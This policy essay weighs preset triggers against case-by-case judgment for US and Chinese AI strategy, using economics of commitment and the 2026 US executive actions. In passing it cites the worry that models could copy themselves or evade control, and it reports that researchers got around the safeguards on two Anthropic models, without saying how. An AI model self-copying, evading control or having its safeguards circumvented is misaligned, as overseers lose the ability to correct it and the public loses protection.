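# Fixed triggers or case-by-case judgment: how the United States and China might decide when to change AI strategy

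## What a trigger is, and what the alternative is

Governments whose companies build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide how fast to develop the technology and how to treat rivals doing the same. The United States and China lead the field. Either could race to build the most capable systems, try to deny the other the chips it needs, or slow down by agreement. A state's posture is its overall stance on these choices at a given time. The technology changes from month to month, so a posture may stop making sense soon after a government adopts it, and each government needs a way to decide when to change.

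A government can decide in advance when and how to change its AI strategy by specifying an indicator to watch, the threshold at which it will act, and what it will do then. A threshold paired with a preset response is called a trigger. Alternatively, the government can follow events and decide when the time comes, which is called discretionary reassessment.

Suppose the United States announces that it will move from racing to a negotiated slowdown once AI does most AI research. This promise is hypothetical, but it resembles current proposals. In July 2026, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing" automated AI development. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without stopping development. Automated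 AI development means AI systems building better AI systems with little human labor. The worry is that each generation of systems could then produce the next one faster than people can test or prepare for it.

### The parts of a trigger

The promise fits in one sentence, but it has six parts, and a government could get any of them wrong.

The indicator is the quantity or event that the government watches. Here it is the share of AI research that AI systems do, which is not precisely defined. IFP splits the research into software engineering, which is writing the code that runs experiments, and "research taste", which is choosing the experiments worth running. It finds clearer evidence of fast progress in software engineering. A government could look at which tasks companies hand over to AI, compare the computing power used for AI-designed and human-designed experiments, or track how often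 a person checks the work. These measures may not change together. The threshold is the level of the indicator at which the government is to act, in this case "most". AI might well write most of the code before it chooses most of the experiments.

Whoever checks whether a trigger has been met needs access to the AI companies, because they keep most of the relevant figures internal and US law mostly does not require disclosure. IFP would send staff of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the US Commerce Department, into the companies, and would have the intelligence agencies track Chinese developers. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) discusses independent evaluators who could see a company's internal models, logs and communications, with government agencies or mutual inspection by competitors as other possibilities.

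A measurement changes nothing until someone with authority declares that it has crossed the threshold, and that person then has to bear the consequences of the response. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how this affected Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, which rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Under the old policy, reaching a higher threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. A president who would have to give up a lead over China would have the same incentive, and probably a stronger one.

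The response is the vaguest part of the example. The United States cannot bring about a negotiated slowdown alone, and according to Leicht and Singer, neither President Trump nor the Chinese government wanted one in September 2026. The United States could promise to propose talks, to pause certain work during talks, or to slow down as soon as China does. It would also have to specify what would slow down. The options Leicht and Singer list are the capabilities of new models, the allocation of computing power, and the way companies divide their resources between running current models and developing new ones.

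An escape clause lets a party set the rule aside under stated conditions or by accepting a stated penalty. For example, the United States might reserve the right to keep racing if a Chinese developer came within a few months of overtaking the American ones. A country may be too afraid to commit to a rule without an escape clause, but if the clause is too loose, the rule hardly binds it.

A government could instead watch the same indicator, through the same observers, and promise nothing. When the share of research passed one half, its officials would meet and decide what to do based on how far ahead of China they were, what had gone wrong lately and whether anyone in Beijing was ready to talk. They might choose exactly the slowdown that the first government promised. The difference is that the first government committed to it beforehand, so others could count on it.

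### From no plan to automatic response

Most real arrangements fall somewhere between these two governments. The table sets out five positions, with the running example in the last column.

| Position | What the government settles in advance | What happens once AI does most AI research |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | Nothing | Officials react if the news reaches them |
| Signpost | What to watch, and why it matters | Officials learn that the case for racing may have weakened |
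| Mandatory review | A duty to decide by a deadline | The president must keep or change the posture and give reasons |
| Trigger with an escape clause | The response, and the conditions for setting it aside | The slowdown offer goes out unless one of those conditions holds |
| Automatic response | The response, with no further decision | Permits for the largest training runs lapse by law |

Signposts come from a planning method that the research institute RAND developed for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when no single forecast seemed reliable enough to plan around. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) tells planners to list the assumptions a plan rests on and identify those that could fail. Planners then define signposts, each "an event or threshold that clearly indicates the changing vulnerability of an assumption". They also look for actions that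 would protect the assumption (or make it fail, if that is better) and actions that would prepare the organization in case it fails.

One of their illustrations is the oil company Shell, which was considering a very expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic. Shell was assuming that gas prices would hold, but they could collapse if Western Europe opened its market to more Soviet gas. So Shell's planners worked out what political change in Moscow would have to look like, and listed people who might lead it, including Mikhail Gorbachev. His rise was a sign that the assumption was in trouble, but it did not oblige Shell to do anything. In the AI case, a plan to race might rest on the assumption that people still set the speed of research, and the share of research that AI does would be a signpost for that assumption.

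IFP's own proposal lies near the middle of the table. The US government would draw up guidelines with risk thresholds for automated AI research, and a breach would "trigger consideration" of moving researchers and computing power toward safety work, society's defenses and wider use of existing AI. This is closer to a mandatory review than to a trigger, because officials could consider the move and decline it. The proposal in Wagman (2026), *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, is closer to a trigger, since specified development steps would slow or pause when agreed indicators show a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards can keep up.

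The positions overlap in practice. A review works much like a trigger if everyone expects it to end in a slowdown, and a president who can waive a trigger with a signature keeps nearly full discretion.

### Restraint, escalation and relaxation

The running example is a trigger for restraint, which commits a state to slow down if the threshold is crossed. A trigger for escalation commits it to race or retaliate, for instance by cutting off chip sales if a rival steals an American model. A trigger for relaxation commits it to lift a restriction, for instance by allowing some of those sales again once inspectors can confirm where the chips are.

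These triggers go wrong in different ways, which is easy to miss because people often call all of them "red lines" or "tripwires". If a restraint trigger fires by mistake, the country loses part of its lead. A mistaken escalation may start a confrontation nobody wanted, and a mistaken relaxation hands over goods that are hard to get back. People will also be tempted to misjudge the triggers in different ways. Officials who dislike a slowdown will want to find that the threshold for restraint is still some way off, while a company waiting to export will want to find that the conditions for relaxation are already met.

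### Binding oneself and threatening a rival

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of why someone would deliberately give up freedom of choice. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he put it as a paradox: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls coming up with the idea in graduate school and then seeing it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

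His example is a house worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Announcing that he will go no higher won't persuade the seller. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price now costs him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who can see this must take $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet is a precommitment, a step taken now that penalizes departing from a chosen response later or makes it impossible.

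The buyer commits himself to a position that hurts the seller, whereas in the running example the United States commits itself to a step that China might welcome, and the hard part is getting Beijing to believe that it will follow through. A precommitment also differs from a threat. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should therefore be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. That plan aims to change what China does. It may need a precommitment if Beijing doubts that Washington would carry out the threat, but a government can also commit to limiting its own conduct without threatening anyone.

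For Schelling, tying one's hands is "a needless surrender of flexibility" unless the other side can see and understand it. This is the difference between a public promise and a private plan. If the president signs a secret order telling agencies to prepare a slowdown for the day AI does most AI research, China won't know about it and can't adjust to it. The order might still help with time inconsistency, a domestic problem in which the plan that is best today will not look best to the same government when it is time to act.

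### If-then commitments

Triggers entered AI policy mainly as "if-then commitments". Holden Karnofsky set out the framework in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, crediting the term to an earlier paper. Under such a commitment, if an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay releasing the model, or even developing it, if necessary.

In the worked example, the tripwire is a model's ability to coach a malicious person with no deep expertise, but perhaps $50,000 and six months, until that person has a substantial chance (say, over 10 percent) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. A developer whose model can do this may offer it only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting such help. The developer must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, well enough that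 terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy nor store the model.

Nobody can test for this capability directly, because that would mean having amateurs try to build a weapon. Developers instead use easier tests, such as questions about biology, and reason that a model that fails these lacks the capability. A model that passes may or may not be dangerous, so the primer allows for a buffer, in which the response can start when tests suggest that the tripwire is near. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) adds "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice, for when easier tests stop being informative. It also proposes six tripwires, all capabilities that might arrive fairly soon, could do tens of billions of dollars or more in damage, and need safeguards that take a long time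 to prepare. One is the ability to automate AI research or speed it up dramatically, which is almost the same as the threshold in the running example.

The primer is written mostly for companies, because most of the discussion in mid-2024 was about companies' voluntary commitments. Karnofsky thought other actors could use the framework too, and expected it to need outside auditors, regulation and probably international coordination in the long run. He suggested an escape clause for the early, voluntary stage that would let a developer stop complying if someone who does not comply is close to building more capable models. That clause is itself a trigger, and it would allow developers to return to racing.

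The framework does not transfer easily to states. A company can respond on its own by holding back a model, but the United States cannot negotiate without China. Auditors and a regulator can also oversee a company, while no higher authority oversees the US and Chinese governments.

### The dispute

People who favor triggers worry most about waiting too long. Wagman argues that intervention may come too late once a model can copy itself or evade control, so the two governments should agree on the warning signs now. One sign she lists is rapid growth in the AI research that AI does on its own. She thinks an agreement on when to slow down is more realistic than a permanent limit on the pace of development, because neither country gains from losing control of such systems, even if they agree on little else. A trigger also lets people who disagree about how soon AI will advance sign the same agreement.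 Someone who expects automated AI research to be decades away gives up little by promising to slow down when it comes, while someone who expects it next year gets a safeguard. Both the Carnegie Endowment primer and IFP make versions of this argument. A rival can also plan around a public promise, but not around an unspoken willingness to reconsider.

Those who prefer judgment doubt that anyone can write the right promise in advance. IFP puts the American lead at about eight months and thinks policy could, at best, stretch it beyond two years. A slowdown that is reasonable with a two-year lead could be reckless with a two-month lead, yet a trigger such as "once AI does most AI research" would apply in both cases. The indicator may also be hard to interpret. Anthropic (2026) reported that the capability levels it had set in advance proved "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, and it replaced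 some of its firm commitments with nonbinding public goals. Karnofsky himself warned in his primer that the risks people prepare for may turn out to be the wrong ones. On this view, a government gets most of the benefit from preparing. It can build the means to measure and verify, work out its options, and leave the choice to whoever is in office at the time, who will know more. IFP leans this way about its own guidelines, which "needn't be followed to the letter" because their main value is in making government and industry plan for what follows a sudden jump in capabilities.

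## Why a government might bind its later self

Economists have argued for restricting a government's later choices, even though it will know more when it makes them. Milton Friedman defended fixed monetary rules in 1948 on the grounds that officials know too little to use their freedom well. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) shows that even a government that knows exactly what its policies will do, and wants only what everyone agrees it should want, can do worse by picking the best action at each moment than by following a rule.

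Their simplest illustration is a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses there, but once houses exist, protecting them with dams and levees is worth the money. The government announces that it won't pay for dams or levees. Builders expect it to change its mind once people live there, so they build anyway, and the army's engineers then put up the levees. Each decision is sensible when the government makes it, but the country would have been better off if a law had banned building there.

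Patents raise the same issue. Once someone has invented a new product, the efficient policy is to let everybody copy it, but if inventors expected that, fewer would bother. So governments set the length of a patent in advance and don't reconsider it for each invention.

Both are cases of time inconsistency, where today's best plan no longer looks best when the time comes to act. By then people have made decisions based on what they expected the government to do. The government takes those decisions as given, so it ignores how expectations of its choice shaped them. In Kydland and Prescott's two-period version, the original plan and the later choice agree only if expectations about the later policy don't affect what people do first, or if what people do first doesn't affect the outcome. The problem can arise without shortsightedness or bad faith. Stokey (2003) pointed out in *"Rules vs. Discretion"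 After Twenty-Five Years* that it can arise even in a society of identical households. The committee that gave Kydland and Prescott the 2004 Nobel Prize noted that the problem affects many policy decisions, including tax rates.

Constant revision can also do harm. Kydland and Prescott simulated a government that kept recalculating the best tax credit for investment while firms kept adjusting to the last one. In one run the first two revisions helped, but performance then declined until it was worse than if the government had left the credit alone. In another run the economy swung more widely with every revision.

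### The temptation to break a promise

How strongly a government is drawn to break a promise that people believe is something Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, were able to calculate. Their government chooses the rate of inflation. Inflation is harmful, but a surprise burst of it has benefits, such as lower unemployment. The cost in each period is

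(a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

where π is actual inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, a measures the harm of inflation and b the benefit of a surprise. Set a and b to 1 to keep the numbers simple.

Suppose the government promises zero inflation and people believe it. If it keeps its promise, the cost is 0. But the government does best by choosing inflation of 1, which makes the cost 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, a gain. Barro and Gordon call this difference of 0.5 the temptation. Because people understand the government's incentives, they come to expect inflation of 1. The government still chooses 1, but nobody is surprised, so there is no benefit and the cost is 0.5. Everyone would be better off if the government had been unable to break its promise.

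### From inflation to a slowdown

The American promise to slow down once AI does most AI research has a similar structure, with data centers in place of the houses on the flood plain. Long before that point, companies decide how many data centers to build, whom to hire and what to tell their investors. If they expect Washington to go through with the slowdown, they have a reason to hold back, or to build for running existing models rather than training new ones. If they expect Washington to give in, they build for a race. When AI reaches the threshold, companies that built for a race have much more to lose, and so do their lenders and employees. A president may look at that investment and conclude, perhaps correctly, that slowing down has become too expensive.

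Elections cause a somewhat different problem. A slowdown would probably bring visible losses before the next vote, and few voters would thank a president for a disaster that didn't happen. In this case the government's priorities change between planning and acting, which Kydland and Prescott did not need to assume. Later economists often model such a change as a bias, in which the government gives some costs more weight when it acts than it did when it planned.

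A close rival is harder to classify as either a temptation or new information. Suppose a Chinese developer is two months behind when the threshold is crossed. This could be a temptation, because no administration likes to give up a lead, and the government that made the promise knew that. It could also be new information, because the earlier government might have promised something else had it known the gap would be so small. Under a strict rule, a president can't respond even when the information is new, but a president with full discretion can present any temptation as new information, and outsiders may have no way to check.

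### How much room to leave

Discretion is valuable when the government will learn things that nobody can write into a rule or verify from outside, such as intelligence about a foreign laboratory. If everything that matters were public, a rule could specify the right response to every situation. Economists have worked out several ways to use that private knowledge while limiting the damage from temptation.

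In Susanne Lohmann's 1992 paper *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. The government can still overrule the banker, but it incurs a penalty for doing so. In ordinary times overruling isn't worth the penalty, and the banker's strict policy stands. After a severe shock the government would accept the penalty, and the banker, knowing this, gives way. The central bank therefore responds "proportionately more strongly to large than to small disturbances". British law similarly lets the Treasury instruct the Bank of England in extreme economic circumstances.

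In the AI case, the slowdown would be the default, and a president who set it aside would face political or legal consequences. Mild consequences would stop a president who merely found the slowdown inconvenient. But a strongly biased president would overrate the benefits of racing and set the slowdown aside anyway. Consequences severe enough to stop that president would sometimes stop a president with good reasons too.

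A government could also set a limit on its later choices. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, asked how much freedom society should give a central bank that knows more than the public but is tempted to create surprise inflation. They found that, under fairly broad conditions, society should cap inflation and let the bank choose any rate below the cap.

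The cap should be tighter when the temptation is stronger. In the 2003 working-paper version, Athey and colleagues solved an example in which the bank's private information is a number that averages zero, and a higher number calls for more inflation. A second number, U, measures the temptation. If U is zero, the bank needs no cap. As U grows, the best cap falls and restricts the bank more often. If the private information ranges from −1 to 1, the bank should have no discretion once U reaches 1. Discretion is worth keeping as long as the facts can change the right choice by more than the temptation changes the bank's choice.

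Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, reached a similar result for a person who wants to save but knows that she will be tempted to spend. She will learn later how urgently she needs money, and no one else will know. Suppose her need will be either 1 or 2, and that when the time comes she will give the future only a fraction of the weight she gives it now. She should leave herself a choice between two levels of saving if that fraction is above one half, and commit to a single level if it is below. If the temptation is weak enough, she can set the two levels at exactly what she now thinks right for each need, and she will still pick the right one when the time comes.

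When needs can fall anywhere in a continuous range, the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving. A tempted person with very urgent needs wants to spend more than any real need could justify, so refusing the excess does no harm. Amador and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a government that values public spending more than its citizens do, and find that the best arrangement always includes a spending limit. Whether that limit is enough by itself depends on how likely each level of need is.

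A comparable AI law might let the president choose the pace of development up to a ceiling, but the comparison with inflation and saving holds only in part. Inflation and saving come in degrees, so a limit can leave plenty of choice below it. If the only options were to slow down or not, the president would have no middle range to choose from. Officials can also measure inflation and saving much more easily than the pace of AI research.

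### When a rule beats judgment

These models describe how the choice between a rule and discretion changes with the temptation, but they don't show how strong a government's bias must be before a crude rule works better than its well-informed judgment. Orphanides (1999) found that when discretion brings useful flexibility, a rule is best only in certain circumstances. A small example with invented numbers shows what those circumstances might be for AI.

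Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that automated AI research is dangerous when a government must decide whether to slow it down. Failing to slow dangerous research (a miss) does 10 units of harm, and slowing safe research (a false alarm) does 1. The decision depends on a score that summarizes the evidence. If the research is safe, the score follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If it is dangerous, the variance is the same but the mean is higher. A rule written in advance can use only the indicators people thought of beforehand, and with those the mean rises to 1.0. A government deciding at the time has better evidence, and with it the mean rises to 1.5, which makes danger easier to tell from safety.

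Slowing down is worthwhile when the score is at least 0.4 times as likely under danger as under safety, because (0.8 × 1) ÷ (0.2 × 10) = 0.4. For a shift of d, this means slowing down when the score exceeds d/2 + ln(0.4)/d, which is −0.42 for the rule and 0.14 for the government. The average loss is 2 times the chance of missing a real danger, plus 0.8 times the chance of a false alarm when the research is safe. For the rule, this is 2 × 0.078 + 0.8 × 0.661, or about 0.69.

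Now suppose the government exaggerates the harm from false alarms. If it counts that harm at three times its true size, it waits until the score is 1.2 times as likely under danger as under safety. If it counts the harm at five times its true size, it waits until the score is twice as likely under danger. The losses in the table are still based on the true harm.

| Who decides | Slows down when the score exceeds | Real dangers missed | False alarms when safe | Average loss |
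|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule | −0.42 | 8% | 66% | 0.69 |
| Unbiased government | 0.14 | 9% | 44% | 0.53 |
| Government that overweights false alarms threefold | 0.87 | 26% | 19% | 0.68 |
| Government that overweights false alarms fivefold | 1.21 | 39% | 11% | 0.86 |

The rule does better than case-by-case judgment once the government's bias passes a little over threefold. With a smaller bias, the government's better evidence makes up for its reluctance to act. A government with a fivefold bias would lose more than 0.80, the loss from ignoring the evidence and always slowing down.

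The break-even point depends on how much better informed the government is. If danger shifts its evidence by 1.2 instead of 1.5, a bias of about 1.85 is enough to make the rule better. The direction of the bias also matters. A government that errs toward caution, treating false alarms as a third as bad as they really are, loses about 0.62, which is still less than the rule does. The case for binding a government therefore depends on suspecting that it will be too slow to act.

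The best rule would also be hard to obey. Because a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the rule requires a slowdown about 71 percent of the time, even at some scores below the average for safe research. Nearly three-quarters of those slowdowns are unnecessary. An administration bound by the rule could plausibly object to it most of the time, and the figure of 0.69 assumes that the administration obeys anyway.

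However, the example leaves out the effect seen in the flood plain case, where people act on what they expect the government to do. It treats the cost of a slowdown as fixed, but if companies believed the rule, they might build less for a race, and a false alarm would then cost less than 1. That benefit arises only if people believe the promise, and it could make a rule worthwhile even for a government with no bias.

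### Who writes the rule

So far the rule's author has been unbiased. But a real government that expects to be tempted later may be tempted now, since the companies, the rival and the next election are already there. If it writes the rule with the same threefold bias, it will set the cutoff at 0.68 instead of −0.42. The average loss is then about 0.95, worse than any row of the table, because the rule combines the government's bias with the poorer evidence. A rule written with a twofold bias loses about 0.78, which is better than leaving the decision to a government with a fivefold bias but worse than leaving it to one with a threefold bias. The value of a rule therefore depends on how much less biased its writers are than the people who would otherwise decide later.

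A government may be more willing to adopt a strict rule now than later. AI companies may have more invested by then, and the officials writing the rule today have less to lose from a strict one because they may be out of office when it applies. A group can also gain from limiting its own power. In an example from Kydland and Prescott, workers who control the government might adopt a constitution that stops them from seizing capitalists' wealth. People save more when they expect to keep their savings, and the extra capital raises wages.

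But promises are also easier to make when the decision is far off. Officials can take credit for a strict rule while expecting their successors to find a way around it. Those who expect to be bound themselves may prefer a weak rule. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) observes that breaking a stronger commitment carries a larger penalty, and that this penalty is a key reason policymakers avoid such commitments. Governments that most need a strict rule may therefore be the least willing to write one.

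Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress pass rules for monetary and fiscal policy that take effect only after two years, so that nobody could legislate for the needs of the moment. They also wanted the rules to be simple, so that everyone would notice a violation, and hard to change except in emergencies. A two-year delay is a serious drawback for AI, because it is three times the eight-month lead that IFP estimates for the United States, and AI might be doing most AI research before the rule took effect. The emergency exception is also a problem, because a president could easily call the crossing of the threshold an emergency.

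### A decision taken once

Central banks set interest rates repeatedly, while a government may face the start of automated AI research only once. This difference matters most for Barro and Gordon's theory, in which concern for its reputation makes a government keep its promise. If the government creates surprise inflation, people don't trust it in the next period, and it gets inflation without the benefit. With a and b still set to 1, a government that breaks a promise of zero inflation gains 0.5 now and loses 0.5 a period later. The later loss counts for less, so the promise fails. The lowest inflation the government can credibly promise is (1 − q)/(1 + q), where q is the weight it gives the next period. That is about 0.05 if q is 0.9 and 0.33 if q is 0.5. If q is 0, as when there is no next period, inflation is 1, the same as with no promise.

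If a decision comes only once, there is no later period in which to punish the government for breaking its word, so q is in effect 0. Reputation also fails to restrain the government over a series of decisions if everyone knows which is the last. The government will break its word in the last period, so nothing it does in the period before can protect its reputation, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Barro and Gordon also expected reputation to weaken during a war, when governments care less about the future and gain more from surprise inflation. A close technological race might have a similar effect.

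The argument for binding holds even if the government makes the decision only once. Builders on the flood plain need to predict the government only once, and the saver chooses her limit once. Athey and colleagues study a central bank that acts repeatedly, but under their main condition the best cap doesn't depend on what the bank did before. Reputation is less effective at enforcing a promise when there is only one decision, so a government that wanted to commit would need something more, such as a law.

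Reputation might still help a little. Barro and Gordon note that it can work even when the end date is known, if people are unsure what kind of policymaker they face. If companies and foreign governments don't know whether an administration keeps costly promises, the administration has a reason to keep smaller AI promises first, since doing so could show them that it does.

The lack of repetition also makes a good rule harder to write. Kydland and Prescott wanted economists to test rules against a sound theory of the economy before governments adopted them. They thought no such theory existed in 1977, and recommended steady policies, such as constant growth of the money supply, until one did. Economists had decades of data on inflation and unemployment, but nobody has a series of past AI thresholds from which to estimate the 20 percent chance of danger or the quality of the evidence, let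 alone how biased a government would be. The nearest evidence on bias is how governments have judged other threats under pressure.

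## How discretionary reassessment works and where it fails

Suppose AI begins to do most AI research at an American company, and the US government has not committed in advance to a response. The government would handle this like most national security questions. Intelligence analysts estimate what has happened, how sure they are, and what China will probably do. Officials from the interested departments review the estimate in committee and pass whatever they can't settle up to the deputy secretaries, then to the cabinet. National Security Council staff turn the result into a short list of options. The president picks one, asks for more work, or does nothing, in which case the United States keeps racing.

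The intelligence estimate should bring in new evidence, but AI companies hold most of it. American intelligence agencies are meant to watch foreigners, and the law limits what they may collect on American companies, so they depend heavily on what companies choose to share. Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025), in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, expect voluntary sharing to fall short as companies have more to lose from openness.

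A committee has difficulty agreeing on what an estimate means. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), writing for OpenAI, interviewed senior national security leaders and concluded that AI's future is unclear enough to support "radically different, and often incompatible" pictures of security. Each department can therefore read the same estimate as support for what it already wanted. If the committee settles on wording that everyone can accept, the president may not learn how deeply the departments disagreed.

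Even a president who wants to act needs agencies that can carry out the decision. The Asia Society, in *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, warns that leaders' support for AI safety talks with China yields only "a channel rather than a process" if no agency can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorize the next step. Presidents also have little time for problems that aren't yet urgent. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, write that policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the worst results and had to scramble. Unless a law requires a review, a president doesn't have to consider whether to change AI strategy.

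### Evidence that no rule foresaw

The best argument for this slow process is that it lets decision-makers consider any fact. A trigger responds only to the indicator chosen in advance, and the right response may depend on other facts.

Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman describe eight possible worlds in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 essay for *Foreign Affairs*. The worlds combine the answers to three questions: whether AI will advance to superintelligence (AI that far outpaces humans) or level off for a long period, whether breakthroughs will be easy or hard to copy, and whether China is really racing for the lead. A government that learned that AI does most AI research would learn something about the first question but very little about the other two. Yet Sullivan and Feldman's advice on restraint varies a good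 deal among the four worlds with superintelligence, which differ only in the answers to those two questions.

| | China is racing | China is not racing |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthroughs are hard to copy | A mutual restraint agreement is plausible but fragile, and Washington might need a crash program | The United States can more comfortably slow down on its own |
| Breakthroughs are easy to copy | The United States probably races defensively; a joint agreement is hard to enforce, but the shared danger might make it more viable | Holding back is more attractive, though China could race in secret |

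Sullivan and Feldman want officials to choose the world they think most likely, test each major policy against it, and hedge against the worst of the others. The government would keep a plan ready for every world. Intelligence agencies would track signals such as the pace of progress and shifts in Chinese investment, and update the odds. When a different world starts to look most likely, senior officials should be prepared to recommend a change.

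These signals are signposts with no set response. Nobody has decided how far the odds must move to justify changing the plan, so officials who like the current one can always say that the odds haven't moved far enough.

### What it is worth to keep options open

Several RAND publications also favor adaptability. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six archetypal strategies and then looks for "no-regret" steps, which make sense whichever strategy the country follows. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) sets aside both winning the race and restricting its pace. It would put avoiding disaster first and leave future decision makers as many options as possible. *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026)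 proposes five lines of effort for contingency planning, on the premise that keeping open the option of working with China later serves American interests.

Economists can calculate the value of keeping an option open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that a planner could develop or leave wild. Development is permanent, but a planner who waits can still develop later. They showed that if better information is coming, the planner should sometimes wait even though the expected benefits of development exceed its expected costs. This holds even for a planner who doesn't mind risk.

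Suppose a government must decide whether to let a company publish the weights of a powerful AI model. Once people have copied the weights, nobody can take them back. To use invented numbers, there is a 70 percent chance that publication is safe and brings 10 units of benefit, and a 30 percent chance that it does 20 units of harm. Publishing now is worth (0.7 × 10) − (0.3 × 20) = 1 unit on average, so it looks worthwhile.

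Suppose that a year of testing would show whether the model is safe, but the delay would reduce the benefit from 10 to 8. The government would publish only a safe model, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 8 = 5.6. That is 4.6 better than publishing now, but the advantage depends on learning something during the year. If the tests were uninformative, publishing late would be worth 5.6 − 6 = −0.4. Waiting is still better with imperfect tests if they never flag a safe model as dangerous and they detect a dangerous one more than about 23 percent of the time.

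The same reasoning favors acting early when delay is the step that can't be undone. In the running example, automated AI research has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and it does 10 units of harm if it is dangerous and nobody slows it. Slowing it for six months while evidence comes in does 1 unit of harm, and the government can lift the slowdown afterward. If the government waits for the evidence instead, there is some chance, c, that it will then be too late to slow the research, perhaps because people no longer understand it well enough to control it. The expected harm from waiting is 0.2 × c × 10, or 2c, which is more than 1 unit when c is above one half. If the chance of danger were 40 percent, c would only have to be above one quarter.

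A slowdown may not be fully reversible either. If the American lead is about eight months, as IFP estimates, a six-month slowdown that China didn't join could use up most of it, and ending the slowdown wouldn't restore it. The government would then have to choose between two irreversible losses, and advice to keep options open wouldn't settle which one to risk.

Egan and colleagues reject a wait-and-see approach to many AI risks because good safeguards take time to develop. They want the government to build "policy agility", the ability to change policy quickly when risks emerge, before it is needed. Their proposals include contingency plans for AI risks, a standing group of agencies led jointly by the National Security Council and the White House science office, and a plan for mandatory testing in case voluntary cooperation fails. They published these proposals in November 2025, seven months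 before the US government hurriedly changed course.

### The American turn of 2026

The Trump administration entered 2026 opposed to AI regulation. By mid-July it was reportedly deciding who could use the most advanced new American models, though no trigger required the change.

AI models that are good at hacking had been getting more attention, and in April Anthropic limited one of them, Mythos, to a handful of partners. Some officials publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI" (Tech Policy Press, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but canceled the event, telling reporters he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China (PBS, *Trump signs executive order*). He had reportedly heard from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from technology executives (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back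 Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before other trusted partners received it. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the final order allowed 30 (BGR 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*).

Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on June 2. Companies take part voluntarily, and the text rules out mandatory licensing. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* explains that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. A discretionary process thus produced something like a trigger, although outsiders can't see the threshold and companies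 don't have to respond.

Ten days later the government took a much more forceful step, which Rasser (2026) describes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Amazon's security researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary, and within about 24 hours the Commerce Department informed Anthropic that it needed a license to provide the models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone, and they stayed down for 18 days.

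The episode shows that discretion can be very fast. The Commerce Department sent its letter less than ten weeks after the limited release of Mythos, under an administration that disliked the idea of regulation. A promise to slow down once AI does most AI research would not have helped, because the worry was hacking.

But the government moved this quickly partly by skipping a proper review. Rasser found it unclear whether anyone independent had checked Amazon's claims. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern. The legal basis was also uncertain, because the government was applying export rules to software that never left American servers. Rasser blames these problems on the lack of a standard process for checking such a claim and choosing a proportionate remedy.

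The policy was also hard to predict. Executives' calls had reportedly helped delay and soften the order in May, and another executive's warning helped shut down two models in June. In mid-July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the government was choosing which companies and agencies could use the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't give approvals for releases. Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that in late July it was still uncertain which models the review would cover and whether it was really voluntary.

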